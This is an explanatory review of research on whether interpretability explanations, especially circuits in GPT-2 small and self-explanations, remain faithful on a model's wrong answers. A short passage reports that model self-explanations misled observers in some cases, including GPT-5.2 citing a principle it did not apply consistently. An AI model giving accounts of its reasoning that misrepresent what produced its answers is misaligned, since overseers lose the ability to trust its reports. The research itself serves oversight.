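# Do interpretability explanations stay faithful on a model's own errors?

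## What a faithful explanation of a wrong answer is

Interpretability research studies why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Its explanations include scores for the words in a prompt, maps of the components inside a network, lists of the concepts active there, and reasons that a language model writes out in plain text. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the output. Faithfulness matters most when a model gets something wrong, because a developer who misjudges the cause of a mistake will probably fix the wrong thing. But researchers usually test explanations on all of a model's outputs together, and most of those outputs are right, so explanations can score well overall even if they are unfaithful on the mistakes.

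*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" as its running example. The right answer is 1.2 m. Suppose a model answers "110 cm", and someone offers three explanations for the error.

- The cue account: 110 is a much bigger number than 1.2, and that crude comparison outweighed the fact that a metre is bigger than a centimetre.
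- The slip account: the model converted 1.2 m to centimetres, got 102 instead of 120, and then correctly judged 110 to be more than 102.
- The textbook account: 1.2 m is 120 cm, and 120 is more than 110.

Most people would believe the slip account, since tired people make that kind of mistake. The textbook account describes flawless arithmetic, but it leads to an answer the model did not give. The evidence favours the cue account, which is unflattering because it means no exact conversion determined the answer. Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open language models and found that errors are concentrated on questions where the number cue and the unit cue favour opposite answers and nearly cancel. They also replaced the internal activity that encodes these two cues with activity from other questions. The answers changed as the cue account predicts, and did so more reliably than when the researchers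 swapped activity encoding the two lengths on a common scale. That second kind of swap still beat chance, so the models do encode some information about the converted lengths. A pattern over thousands of questions doesn't establish the cause of any single answer, but it makes the cue account the most likely explanation.

Correctness, plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties. An output such as "110 cm" is correct if it matches the right answer. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it matches how the model produced the output. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can miss the computations that shaped an answer, and can therefore hide the model's reliance on a spurious pattern.

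Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, point out that faithfulness is judged against the model's decision process, not the truth, so a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may show why the model erred. For example, a US lender who refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that one purpose of these notices is to let people correct errors. If a scoring model turned down an applicant because of a false entry in a credit file, the applicant can find that entry only if the notice identifies it. A plausible reason that played no part in the refusal would lead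 the applicant to try to fix something else.

### Faithfulness as a prediction that can fail

"What produced the output" needs a sharper meaning before anyone can measure it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, supply one for attributions, and it carries over to other explanations. Choose a family of interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the input or to the model's internal activity. For each intervention, work out from the explanation alone how far the output score should move. Then make the change, run the model and see how far the score does move. The explanation is faithful, for that family and for a tolerance ξ, if

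|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

Madsen and colleagues add that testing an explanation by altering the input is valid only if training has prepared the model for such alterations. Otherwise, the model's output may only show how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

The three accounts of "110 cm" make different predictions. If the question becomes "which is larger, 100 cm or 1.2 m?", the cue account predicts that the model will err again and answer "100 cm", because 100 is still far larger than 1.2. The slip account predicts "1.2 m", because the model should now compare 100 with 102. The textbook account also predicts "1.2 m", but it has already failed because it predicted the same answer to the original question. This test depends only on the model's behaviour, not on which answer is correct.

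Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on which interventions are used to test it. For example, a model might label a customer's message a complaint with probability 0.9 if it contains "refund" or "broken" or both, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose a message contains both words and an explanation names only "refund". Deleting everything except "refund" leaves the probability at 0.9, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test. Deleting only "refund" also leaves it at 0.9, because "broken" is still there, so the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test, which requires a large drop. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third test, infidelity, which compares predicted and observed score changes. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness means that explanations are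 judged against the model's behaviour, but it doesn't specify exactly what an explanation claims about that behaviour. A difference between right and wrong answers under one test therefore need not appear under another.

### The other meaning of the word

Much of the literature on hallucination uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to describe a model's output. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) defines it as the degree to which an output stays accurate and consistent with a source or the known truth. A summary that invents a figure is unfaithful in this sense, regardless of what happened inside the model.

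*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes the two meanings of faithfulness. Process faithfulness, the meaning that matters here, means that written reasoning reflects the model's real decision process. Context faithfulness means that the documents the model received support each step of the reasoning. The paper's benchmark measures context faithfulness. Human annotators judged 2,044 steps in 437 chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer). Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The rate in ordinary use is probably different, since the team picked chains on which automatic judges had disagreed, but the result shows that support in the documents and correctness can be only loosely related.

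Confusing context faithfulness with process faithfulness would undermine any study of errors. A hallucination that its source doesn't support is context-unfaithful by definition, so a finding that context faithfulness falls on hallucinations would add nothing. The reasoning behind a hallucination may or may not be process-faithful. For example, if a model invents a fact, writes it into its reasoning and bases its answer on it, the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

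### Four families of explanation

Attribution gives each part of the input, or each internal component, a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest method removes a word and records how far the output's score falls. Other methods estimate the effect from the model's sensitivity to tiny changes, which can mislead about the effect of removing the word entirely. The usual check is a deletion test, which removes the parts with the highest attribution scores. If the ranking is faithful, the output's score should drop sharply. But the model may not have been trained on sentences with missing words, so the gap itself may affect the output. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by training their model, Steerling-8B, on text with masked words.

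Concept explanations use ideas a person would recognise, such as "sports" or "formal tone", which researchers find in a network's internal activity or build into its design. In Steerling-8B, the score of each candidate word is a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder that no concept covers. To test such an explanation, researchers strengthen or suppress a concept and check whether the output changes by the stated amount. Detecting a concept in the network's activity is not enough, because the model may carry that information without using it. A concept's label can also be incomplete even when its stated effect is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender.

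A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind some behaviour. The standard test is ablation, in which researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit, for instance with its average over other prompts, and check whether the circuit still behaves like the full model. A common measure is how much higher the correct answer scores than a wrong one, on average. A circuit can do well on this measure while answering correctly where the full model errs, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also counts how often a circuit reproduces the model's wrong answers.

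Self-explanations are accounts that the model itself writes, before or after answering. One test is whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed other language models a question and a model's answer to it, with or without the model's explanation, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question. They measured the gain in accuracy from the explanation as a share of the largest gain possible, so an observer who goes from 80% to 85% has achieved a quarter of the possible gain. Across 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, this share was between 11% and 37%. The explanations also misled every observer in roughly 5–15% of cases. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men unless it swerved into four women.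 It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. The averages combine right and wrong answers, so they show that self-explanations carry real information about the model, but not whether the misleading ones cluster on its mistakes.

### Which question the explanation answers

Suppose a model answers "110 cm" when the right answer is "1.2 m". "Why did the model get this wrong?" can then mean at least three things: why it answered "110 cm", why it did not answer "1.2 m", or why it answered "110 cm" rather than "1.2 m". An attribution method would target the score of the model's answer for the first question, the score of the right answer for the second, and the difference between the two scores for the third.

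Philosophers and psychologists have long held that everyday explanations tell us why one thing happened rather than another, even when nobody states the alternative. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of that work, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. This is a good explanation of why she did not leave the door closed, but a poor one of why she did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would be an equally good reason to do that. The event to be explained is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. In one example, a model reads a short biography and labels its subject a dentist. Which words count as the reason depends on whether the foil is "accountant" or "surgeon", because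 a mention of surgery helps rule out "accountant" but not "surgeon".

The choice can change an attribution completely. Suppose the prompt contains the instruction "answer with one of the two quantities", and this phrase raises the scores of both "110 cm" and "1.2 m" by 2 points. The phrase then counts as a major cause of the answer "110 cm", but not as a cause of "110 cm" rather than "1.2 m", because it leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. The contrast is usually more useful for debugging. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model failures by explaining the score of the wrong token minus the score of a correct alternative. This method requires a foil, meaning a correct answer to compare against. An arithmetic question has an obvious foil, but a rambling paragraph with a false claim in the middle may have dozens of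 acceptable replacements, or none that differs by a single word.

An analyst can easily set up an attribution method to explain the dataset's correct label instead of the model's output. This mistake goes unnoticed when the model is right, because the label and the output are the same. On a wrong answer, the method explains an output the model never gave, so it may do badly on a test against the model's real output. The analyst's setup would then be the cause of the poor results on errors. Shanklin and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the score as that of the class the model predicts, and holding that class fixed while the input changes.

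### How an average hides the errors

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 970 right and 30 wrong, and an explanation counts as a match when it leads to the same output as the model. If explanations match on 98% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, the expected overall score is (950.6 + 4.5) / 1,000, or about 95.5%. The correctness gap, which is explanation quality on right answers minus quality on wrong ones, is 83 percentage points, but it can't be seen from the overall score.

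In general, with an error rate *e*,

overall score = (1 − *e*) × score on right answers + *e* × score on wrong answers.

With 30 errors in 1,000, an explanation that matched none of the mistakes would still score 95.1% overall, and one that matched all of them would score 98.1%. The problem gets worse as models improve. If the model made only 10 errors in 1,000 and both match rates stayed the same, the overall score would rise to 97.2%, although the explanation would be no better.

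The length comparisons show a similar pattern. Sasaki and colleagues tested how well the textbook rule, the true difference in length on a logarithmic scale, predicts how strongly a model prefers one answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, the rule explained 69% of the variation over all metric-length questions. On close calls, where the longer length is less than about 1.6 times the shorter and errors are most common, it explained 2%. Part of that drop is mechanical, because a predictor that barely varies can't explain much. But the direction of the two crude cues alone still explained 76% of the variation on the same close calls. This subset mixes right and wrong answers, so it is not a clean measurement of errors, but it shows that an account of the correct rule can fit well overall and be nearly useless where errors are most common.

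### Why there might be a gap, and why there might not

A model's errors tend to fall on unusual inputs, where an explanation method's simplifying assumptions, for example that the model behaves almost linearly near the input, may be least accurate. Errors also tend to occur when the margin, the difference between the model's scores for its first and second choices, is small. If the scores are 9.0 and 4.0, an explanation that misjudges their difference by 0.2 still picks the same answer as the model. If they are 5.1 and 5.0, the same inaccuracy can change its answer. A test that counts matching answers would then report lower faithfulness on errors, even though the explanation approximates the scores equally well in both cases.

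Other reasons come from how researchers develop the methods. They typically choose a task because a model can do it, then look for the mechanism behind its success. Self-explanations face a related difficulty, though this is more of a conjecture. The standard justification for a right answer may well match what the model did, but a wrong answer has no sound justification, so the model has to either report the flawed reason behind it or make up one that sounds better.

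There is a simple and rather strong case for expecting explanations to be as faithful on wrong answers as on right ones. Post-hoc methods, as Teofili and colleagues describe them, explain a finished output from outside the model. A typical one masks or replaces parts of the input, runs the model on each variant and fits a simple formula to the outputs. It never uses the correct answer, so it runs the same way whether the model was right or wrong. If a gap in faithfulness appears anyway, it has to come from something that accompanies errors, such as a thin margin between the model's answer and the runner-up. In that case, comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins should shrink the gap.

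However, finding an explanation without using the correct answer doesn't guarantee that it will be faithful on errors. Zhang and colleagues found that matching margins narrowed some of the gaps in their circuits but not others. Several of those circuits came from searches designed to match all of the model's output probabilities, without specifically rewarding the correct answer.

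## Circuits that reproduce a model's right answers but not its mistakes

Circuits allow an unusually direct test of whether an explanation stays faithful on errors, because researchers can run a circuit as a small model and compare its answers with the full model's, prompt by prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this for circuits worked out by hand and for circuits found by search algorithms. On the task they studied most closely, the circuits nearly always reproduced the model's right answers but usually did not reproduce its wrong ones.

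### How researchers test a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced that task, called indirect object identification. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the other in about 99% of such sentences. It has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of them. In their account, some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) turn this into a signal against "John", and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

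Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with mean ablation. They kept its 26 heads running and replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Because no name repeats in those sentences, the averages preserve the grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. If the output still favours "Mary", the 26 heads must have carried that information. On average, the full model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one. The circuit came within 0.46 points of that, so they credited it with 87% of the model's performance.

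A circuit can reverse a model's mistakes and still nearly match the model's average preference for the right name. Suppose a model favours the right name by 3.6 points on each of 99 prompts and the wrong name by 0.2 points on one more. A circuit that matches the model exactly on the 99 prompts, but favours the right name by 0.2 points on the last, averages 3.566 points, compared with the model's 3.562.

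Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the indirect-object circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and that its score depends heavily on the kind of ablation. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the prompts on which circuit and model differ most. For the indirect-object circuit, those prompts often mentioned a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace. Zhang and colleagues later separated the prompts that the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

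### Agreement on right answers and on errors

For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues fixed a set of candidate answers and took the highest-scoring candidate as the choice, both for the model and for the circuit. They then calculated two percentages:

- agreement on right answers: of the prompts that the model gets right, the share on which the circuit makes the same choice
- agreement on errors: of the prompts that the model gets wrong, the share on which the circuit makes the same wrong choice

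The first minus the second is the correctness gap. The correct answer serves only to sort the prompts into two groups.

One of their examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right name is Sara, but GPT-2 small gives Courtney a higher probability. These two names are the only candidates, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error always gives the correct answer. Such a circuit is a worse explanation of the model because it does the task better than the model. With more than two candidates, a circuit can also fail to reproduce an error by giving a different wrong answer.

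GPT-2 small got 884 of the 100,000 prompts in the indirect-object test set wrong. Zhang and colleagues scored the circuits on all 884 errors and on a sample of 10,000 right answers. In their second task, a four-layer model completes the documentation of Python functions. If a function takes the arguments "path", "mode" and "owner", and the documentation has covered the first two, the next entry should be "owner". The model chooses among 14 candidates and gets 35% of the prompts wrong.

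They also took six combinations of model and task from the benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Five use multiple-choice science questions from the ARC collection, which has an easy and a challenge set, and the sixth uses subtraction. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, with error rates from about 6% to 46%. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and nobody has yet run this comparison on a frontier model.

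The circuits came from manual work and three algorithms. The manual circuits, which included the 26 heads, covered the first two tasks. ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, tries removing connections between components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the model's output. EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from the model's sensitivity to small changes, measured at several steps between an altered prompt and the real one, and keeps the most important connections. Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off while keeping the output close to the original. Zhang and colleagues used Edge Pruning only on the indirect-object task, and only EAP-IG on the benchmark. For the first two tasks, all three algorithms selected connections to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, without using the correct answer.

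Zhang and colleagues also varied the ablation, using resample ablation and optimal ablation as well as mean ablation. Resample ablation copies in the activity from a single altered prompt. Optimal ablation replaces each component with a constant chosen to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

The table gives the percentage agreement with GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task under mean ablation. Its last two columns compare errors with right answers decided by equally narrow margins.

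| Circuit | All right answers | All errors | Close right answers | Matched errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 11.3 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1 | 41.7 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.0 | 11.1 |

The manual circuit chose the correct name on about 750 of the model's 884 errors, so it failed to reproduce them. Overall, it agreed with the model about 98.8% of the time, slightly less than the 99.1% that always choosing the correct name would achieve. EAP-IG did best on errors, but its circuit has 16 times as many connections as ACDC's, so some of its advantage may come from leaving more of the model in place.

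Optimal ablation, which should give a circuit its best chance of matching the model, raised the manual circuit's agreement with the model to about 100% on right answers but lowered it to 10.0% on errors.

Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes these sentences correctly, so its rare mistakes arguably lie outside their claim. They also used the circuit to predict a new kind of error. The circuit works by detecting the name that occurs twice, so a second mention of "Mary" should make the model more likely to choose the wrong name. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was only 0.4%. So an account of the right answers can help predict some mistakes, although Wang and colleagues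 concede that they could have found these examples without the circuit and that they don't fully understand what happens in them.

The objection is weaker for the circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, because those searches aimed to match everything the model outputs. Accepting the objection also means giving up the use of circuits that matters most here, which is explaining errors. If a circuit explains only successes, a developer can't use it to find out why GPT-2 small wrongly answered "Courtney".

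### Rare errors, close calls and biased outputs

The gap doesn't always appear. On the Python task, the EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation reproduced slightly more of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its right answers (65.6%). Chance can't explain the match on errors, since a random pick among 14 candidates would match about 7% of the time. Under resample ablation, both figures were 66.3%. But under both methods the circuit lost about a third of the model's right answers, so it isn't an especially good account of either group. Under optimal ablation, it kept about 90% of right answers and 60.0% of errors, a gap of about 30 points.

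A small gap can also result from a circuit matching the model poorly on both right answers and errors. The manual circuit for the Python task had a gap of 41 points under mean ablation and 8 under resample ablation, almost entirely because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Agreement on errors rose from 35.8% to 38.9%.

#### Too few errors to learn from

Perhaps the search algorithms were run on too few errors. In the indirect-object task, the model answered only 135 of the 13,000 discovery prompts incorrectly. Algorithms such as EAP-IG score each connection on every prompt and then average the scores, so a connection that matters only for errors would have an average score close to zero.

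Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran circuit discovery on Llama-3.1 8B with a half-and-half mixture of addition problems and a task about which object is in which box. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means that it matches the full model's average performance. A circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. A single circuit can therefore contain two mechanisms if the discovery set has enough examples of both tasks. If errors involve computations of their own, a search on a discovery set with 1% errors is unlikely to include them. Errors are also scarce because Rai and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, prefer tasks that the model does well.

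But the scarcity of errors can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used 1,119 challenge questions to find circuits in Gemma, and Gemma answered 430 of them (38.4%) wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

In a follow-up with ACDC on the indirect-object task, they reweighted the discovery prompts so that errors counted for half of the total. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Among 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers. A discovery set with 500 different errors and 500 right answers gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers.

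#### Close calls

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because most errors have small margins. They paired each error, where possible, with a right answer whose margin was within 0.1 points of its own. They found matches for 805 of the 884 indirect-object errors and all but two of the 3,536 errors on the Python task.

On some science questions, matching errors with equally close right answers removed or reversed the gap. A Llama circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers on the challenge set, but only 46.7% of those that were as close as the errors. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors. This circuit evidently does badly on close calls in general, and most of the model's mistakes are close calls. But for Gemma on the easy questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three circuit sizes. For subtraction, only 20 of 56 errors could be matched, which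 is too few to support a conclusion.

On the indirect-object task, the gaps remained after matching for every circuit and every kind of ablation. Because there are only two candidates, we can also use the matched figures to work out how often each circuit chose the correct name. The ACDC circuit chose it on 91.1% of the close prompts that the model got right and 88.7% of those it got wrong, so the circuit's choice is almost no help in predicting whether GPT-2 small will make a mistake. The manual circuit's choice is a better predictor, at 94.9% and 85.2%, and the EAP-IG circuit's is better still, at 81.9% and 57.6%.

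Resample ablation raised the manual circuit's agreement with the model on all errors from 15.2% to 40.6%, but seems to have done so mainly by making the circuit choose the wrong name more often, whether or not the model did. On matched prompts under resample ablation, the circuit chose the correct name 71.3% of the time when the model was right and 60.0% of the time when the model was wrong. This 11-point difference is hardly larger than the 10-point difference under mean ablation.

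#### A bias in the output

A circuit could also miss errors because its output leans too far towards the correct answer. Under mean ablation, for example, Edge Pruning's circuits favoured the right name by more than the full model did. For Qwen on 169 held-out challenge questions, a fixed adjustment to the score of each answer letter raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 38.5% to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on right answers. Much of the disagreement apparently came from a constant preference among the letters A to D. The adjustment makes the circuit a better predictor of the model, but it doesn't show which components produce the model's own preferences. The next experiment tested whether such a bias also explains the indirect-object gap.

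### Repairing the indirect-object circuit

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the parts of GPT-2 small that the manual circuit lacked. They started from the circuit's 26 heads, each used at one place in the sentence, such as the second "John" or the final word. The search could restore any of the model's 144 heads at any of 25 places, which gave 3,574 possible additions.

At each step, the team picked out promising additions using an estimate based on the model's sensitivity to small changes. They then ran each proposed circuit on all 42,584 training prompts, which included 463 errors. A circuit scored well if it reproduced more errors, lost few right answers and added few heads. Finally, they removed every addition the circuit didn't need. That left 63 restored head positions, which more than tripled the size of the original circuit.

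They froze this extended circuit and tested it on 26,000 other prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.2%), and the extended one reproduced 169 (75.1%). Agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit therefore reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers, a far better tradeoff than reweighting had achieved. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the team's limit of 0.5.

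Restoring almost any part of a model might bring a circuit closer to it, so the team also built random extensions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Size therefore accounts for some of the improvement, but even the best random extension falls well short of 75.1%. The second control kept the original circuit but shifted its output towards the subject's name by a fixed amount, chosen to lose about as many right answers as the extension did. It reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so a general bias towards the correct name explains little of the original circuit's failure. To reproduce most of the mistakes, a circuit needs information about which prompts the model will get wrong, and the 63 restored positions supply much of it.

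The improvement also held under resample ablation, which the search had not used. Agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on right answers.

#### Two ways to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues next traced how the restored heads produced the 137 additional errors. An attention head computes a query at the position where it writes its output and a key at each position it can read from, and it copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query. A head can therefore copy the wrong name because something has changed the query or one of the keys.

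The first computation they traced changes the query. In the Sara and Courtney sentence, restored heads carry information about the object, "bone". This alters what the S-inhibition heads pick up from the second "Courtney" and weakens their signal against that name. The name movers then read more from "Courtney" and copy it to the output. Three experiments support this account:

- The team took only the altered part of the S-inhibition signal and inserted it into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. That was enough to produce the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.
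- In the extended circuit, they replaced the information that restored heads carried from the object with the corresponding information from a sentence about a snack. The circuit now gave the correct name on 107 of the 137.
- They repeated the replacement while holding the S-inhibition heads' output at its earlier value. Of the 107 corrections, 68 disappeared.

The last result suggests that most of the object's influence passes through the S-inhibition heads, but 39 corrections remained, so some of it passes through other parts of the model. The experiments also do not show what about a bone makes its effect different from a snack's.

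In the second computation, five restored heads in the model's first layer alter how the network represents the correct name, which changes its keys before any name mover reads it. When the team inserted these keys into the original circuit at the position of the correct name, the circuit made the model's mistake on 35 of the 137 prompts. Changing the keys at any other position reproduced none of the mistakes. With the altered keys, the ordinary name movers copy less of the correct name, while negative name movers, heads that lower the score of whatever name they read, read more of it. The first change alone reproduced the mistake on 120 prompts, so on at least 18 prompts either change is enough by itself.

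Other work on GPT-2 small also links its errors to the object being given, such as the kisses and necklaces in the earlier circuit study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) let the model continue 300 such sentences freely and counted any continuation other than the right name as a failure. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the sentences in which someone gave "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. These rates aren't comparable with the 884 errors in 100,000, because there the model only had to choose between two names.

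Their follow-up shows how easy it is to misread such a pattern. The internal feature most strongly associated with failure was one for cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model had confused two senses of "keys". If so, removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the "keys" sentences, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The word clearly matters, but this feature was not the cause of the errors, or at least not a sufficient one. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by changing the object's information and observing that the answer changed.

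### What a reproduced error does not prove

Zhang and colleagues hold that a circuit must reproduce a model's errors to explain its behaviour, but that reproducing them is not enough. For example, the output shift added 14 reproduced errors to the original circuit's 32, but it does not explain why any of them happened.

Even a circuit that matches all of a model's answers, right and wrong, may not capture how the model reaches them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had learned to report whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many circuits within it reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often allowed several incompatible interpretations of what its parts compute.

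Close calls may make this worse. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, "Scar". Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the hero usually made three small language models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. Of the 28 cases in which the full set changed the answer, 17 had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change it alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases with smaller margins, but only 4 of the 13 with larger ones. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, a typical model error, being a close call, will have several possible causes, each sufficient on its own, and finding one won't show which of them produced the error.

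The evidence for the traced computations is stronger than that, because the inserted activity came from runs on the same prompts that the model got wrong. But the object experiments ran inside the extended circuit, which omits many of GPT-2 small's heads, so the full model might reach "Courtney" partly by other means.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that methods in the EAP family give unstable results, because a connection's importance varies from one input to the next and the final selection magnifies small differences. Zhang and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation in which circuit the search finds. This instability is unlikely to erase the gap of 57 to 87 points on the indirect-object task, but rerunning the search on different prompts could well change the smaller gaps on the science questions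 and the slight advantage for errors on the Python task.

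## Heatmaps and feature scores where classifiers are wrong or unsure

Heatmaps and lists of feature scores don't produce answers that researchers can compare with the model's, as circuits do, so researchers have to test them less directly. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which sort images, texts or rows of a table into fixed classes. Very little of it compares right predictions with wrong ones. More often, researchers have compared confident predictions with uncertain ones, or familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, and these comparisons provide only indirect evidence about errors.

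### How the methods compute their scores

Grad-CAM makes heatmaps for image classifiers. The last layers of such a network divide the image into a coarse grid, often 7 × 7, and at each cell many channels respond to different visual patterns. Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the predicted class's score is to each channel, averages this over the grid and uses the result as the channel's weight. For each cell,

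heat = max(0, sum over channels of weight × activity at that cell).

If a feather channel has weight 2 and activity 3 at some grid cell, and a leaf channel has weight −1 and activity 4 there, the cell's heat is 6 − 4 = 2. Grad-CAM then stretches the grid to the size of the image, which makes its maps blurry.

The heatmap calculation uses whichever class the model chose. In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) added noise to a photograph of a dog until the image classifier VGG-16 labelled it "coral reef". The Grad-CAM map for that prediction marks the regions that raised the "coral reef" score.

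SHAP and LIME score named features, such as the words in a message or the columns in a table. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output from each one. In the complaint classifier from earlier, either "refund" or "broken" is enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. When a message has both words, whichever SHAP adds first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of 0.4. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on thousands of altered copies of the input, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the scores.

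### What a deletion test measures

 To run a deletion test on an image classifier, as *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes it, researchers remove pixels in order of importance and plot the class probability against the share removed. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts as a good result. For text and tables, researchers more often average the drops:

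deletion score = (1/N) × sum over i of [output on the full input − output without the top i features],

where N is the number of features and a higher score is better. *EvalAttAI* (2023) compares the fall with what happens when pixels disappear in random order, since deleting enough of any image will eventually change the output.

The score also depends on how the model works. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two models that add up four weighted inputs. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1.0 when every input is present, and each model's weights are a perfect attribution. But the first model's deletion score is 0.75 and the second's is 0.90, because the second relies mostly on one input. If a classifier's mistakes tend to rest on many weak cues, those mistakes will get lower deletion scores even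 with perfect attributions.

Confidence causes a similar problem. Suppose removing the top features lowers a model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.15 on a right answer, and from 0.45 to 0.07 on a wrong one.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before removal | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Confidence after removal | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Raw drop | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Proportional drop | 84% | 84% |
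| Drop in log-odds | 4.7 | 2.4 |

Both answers lost the same proportion of their starting probability. The raw drop is less than half as large on the wrong answer, but this doesn't establish a loss of faithfulness, because an answer that starts at 0.45 can't lose 0.80. Converting the probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), doesn't remove the difference between the drops. Anyone who reports a gap in deletion scores between correct and wrong answers therefore has to show that it isn't just a gap in confidence.

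Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the worst and best scores that any ordering of the features could achieve for that model and input. Both of their additive models then score a perfect 1. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every ordering, about 479 million for a 12-word text, so they use an approximate search for longer texts.

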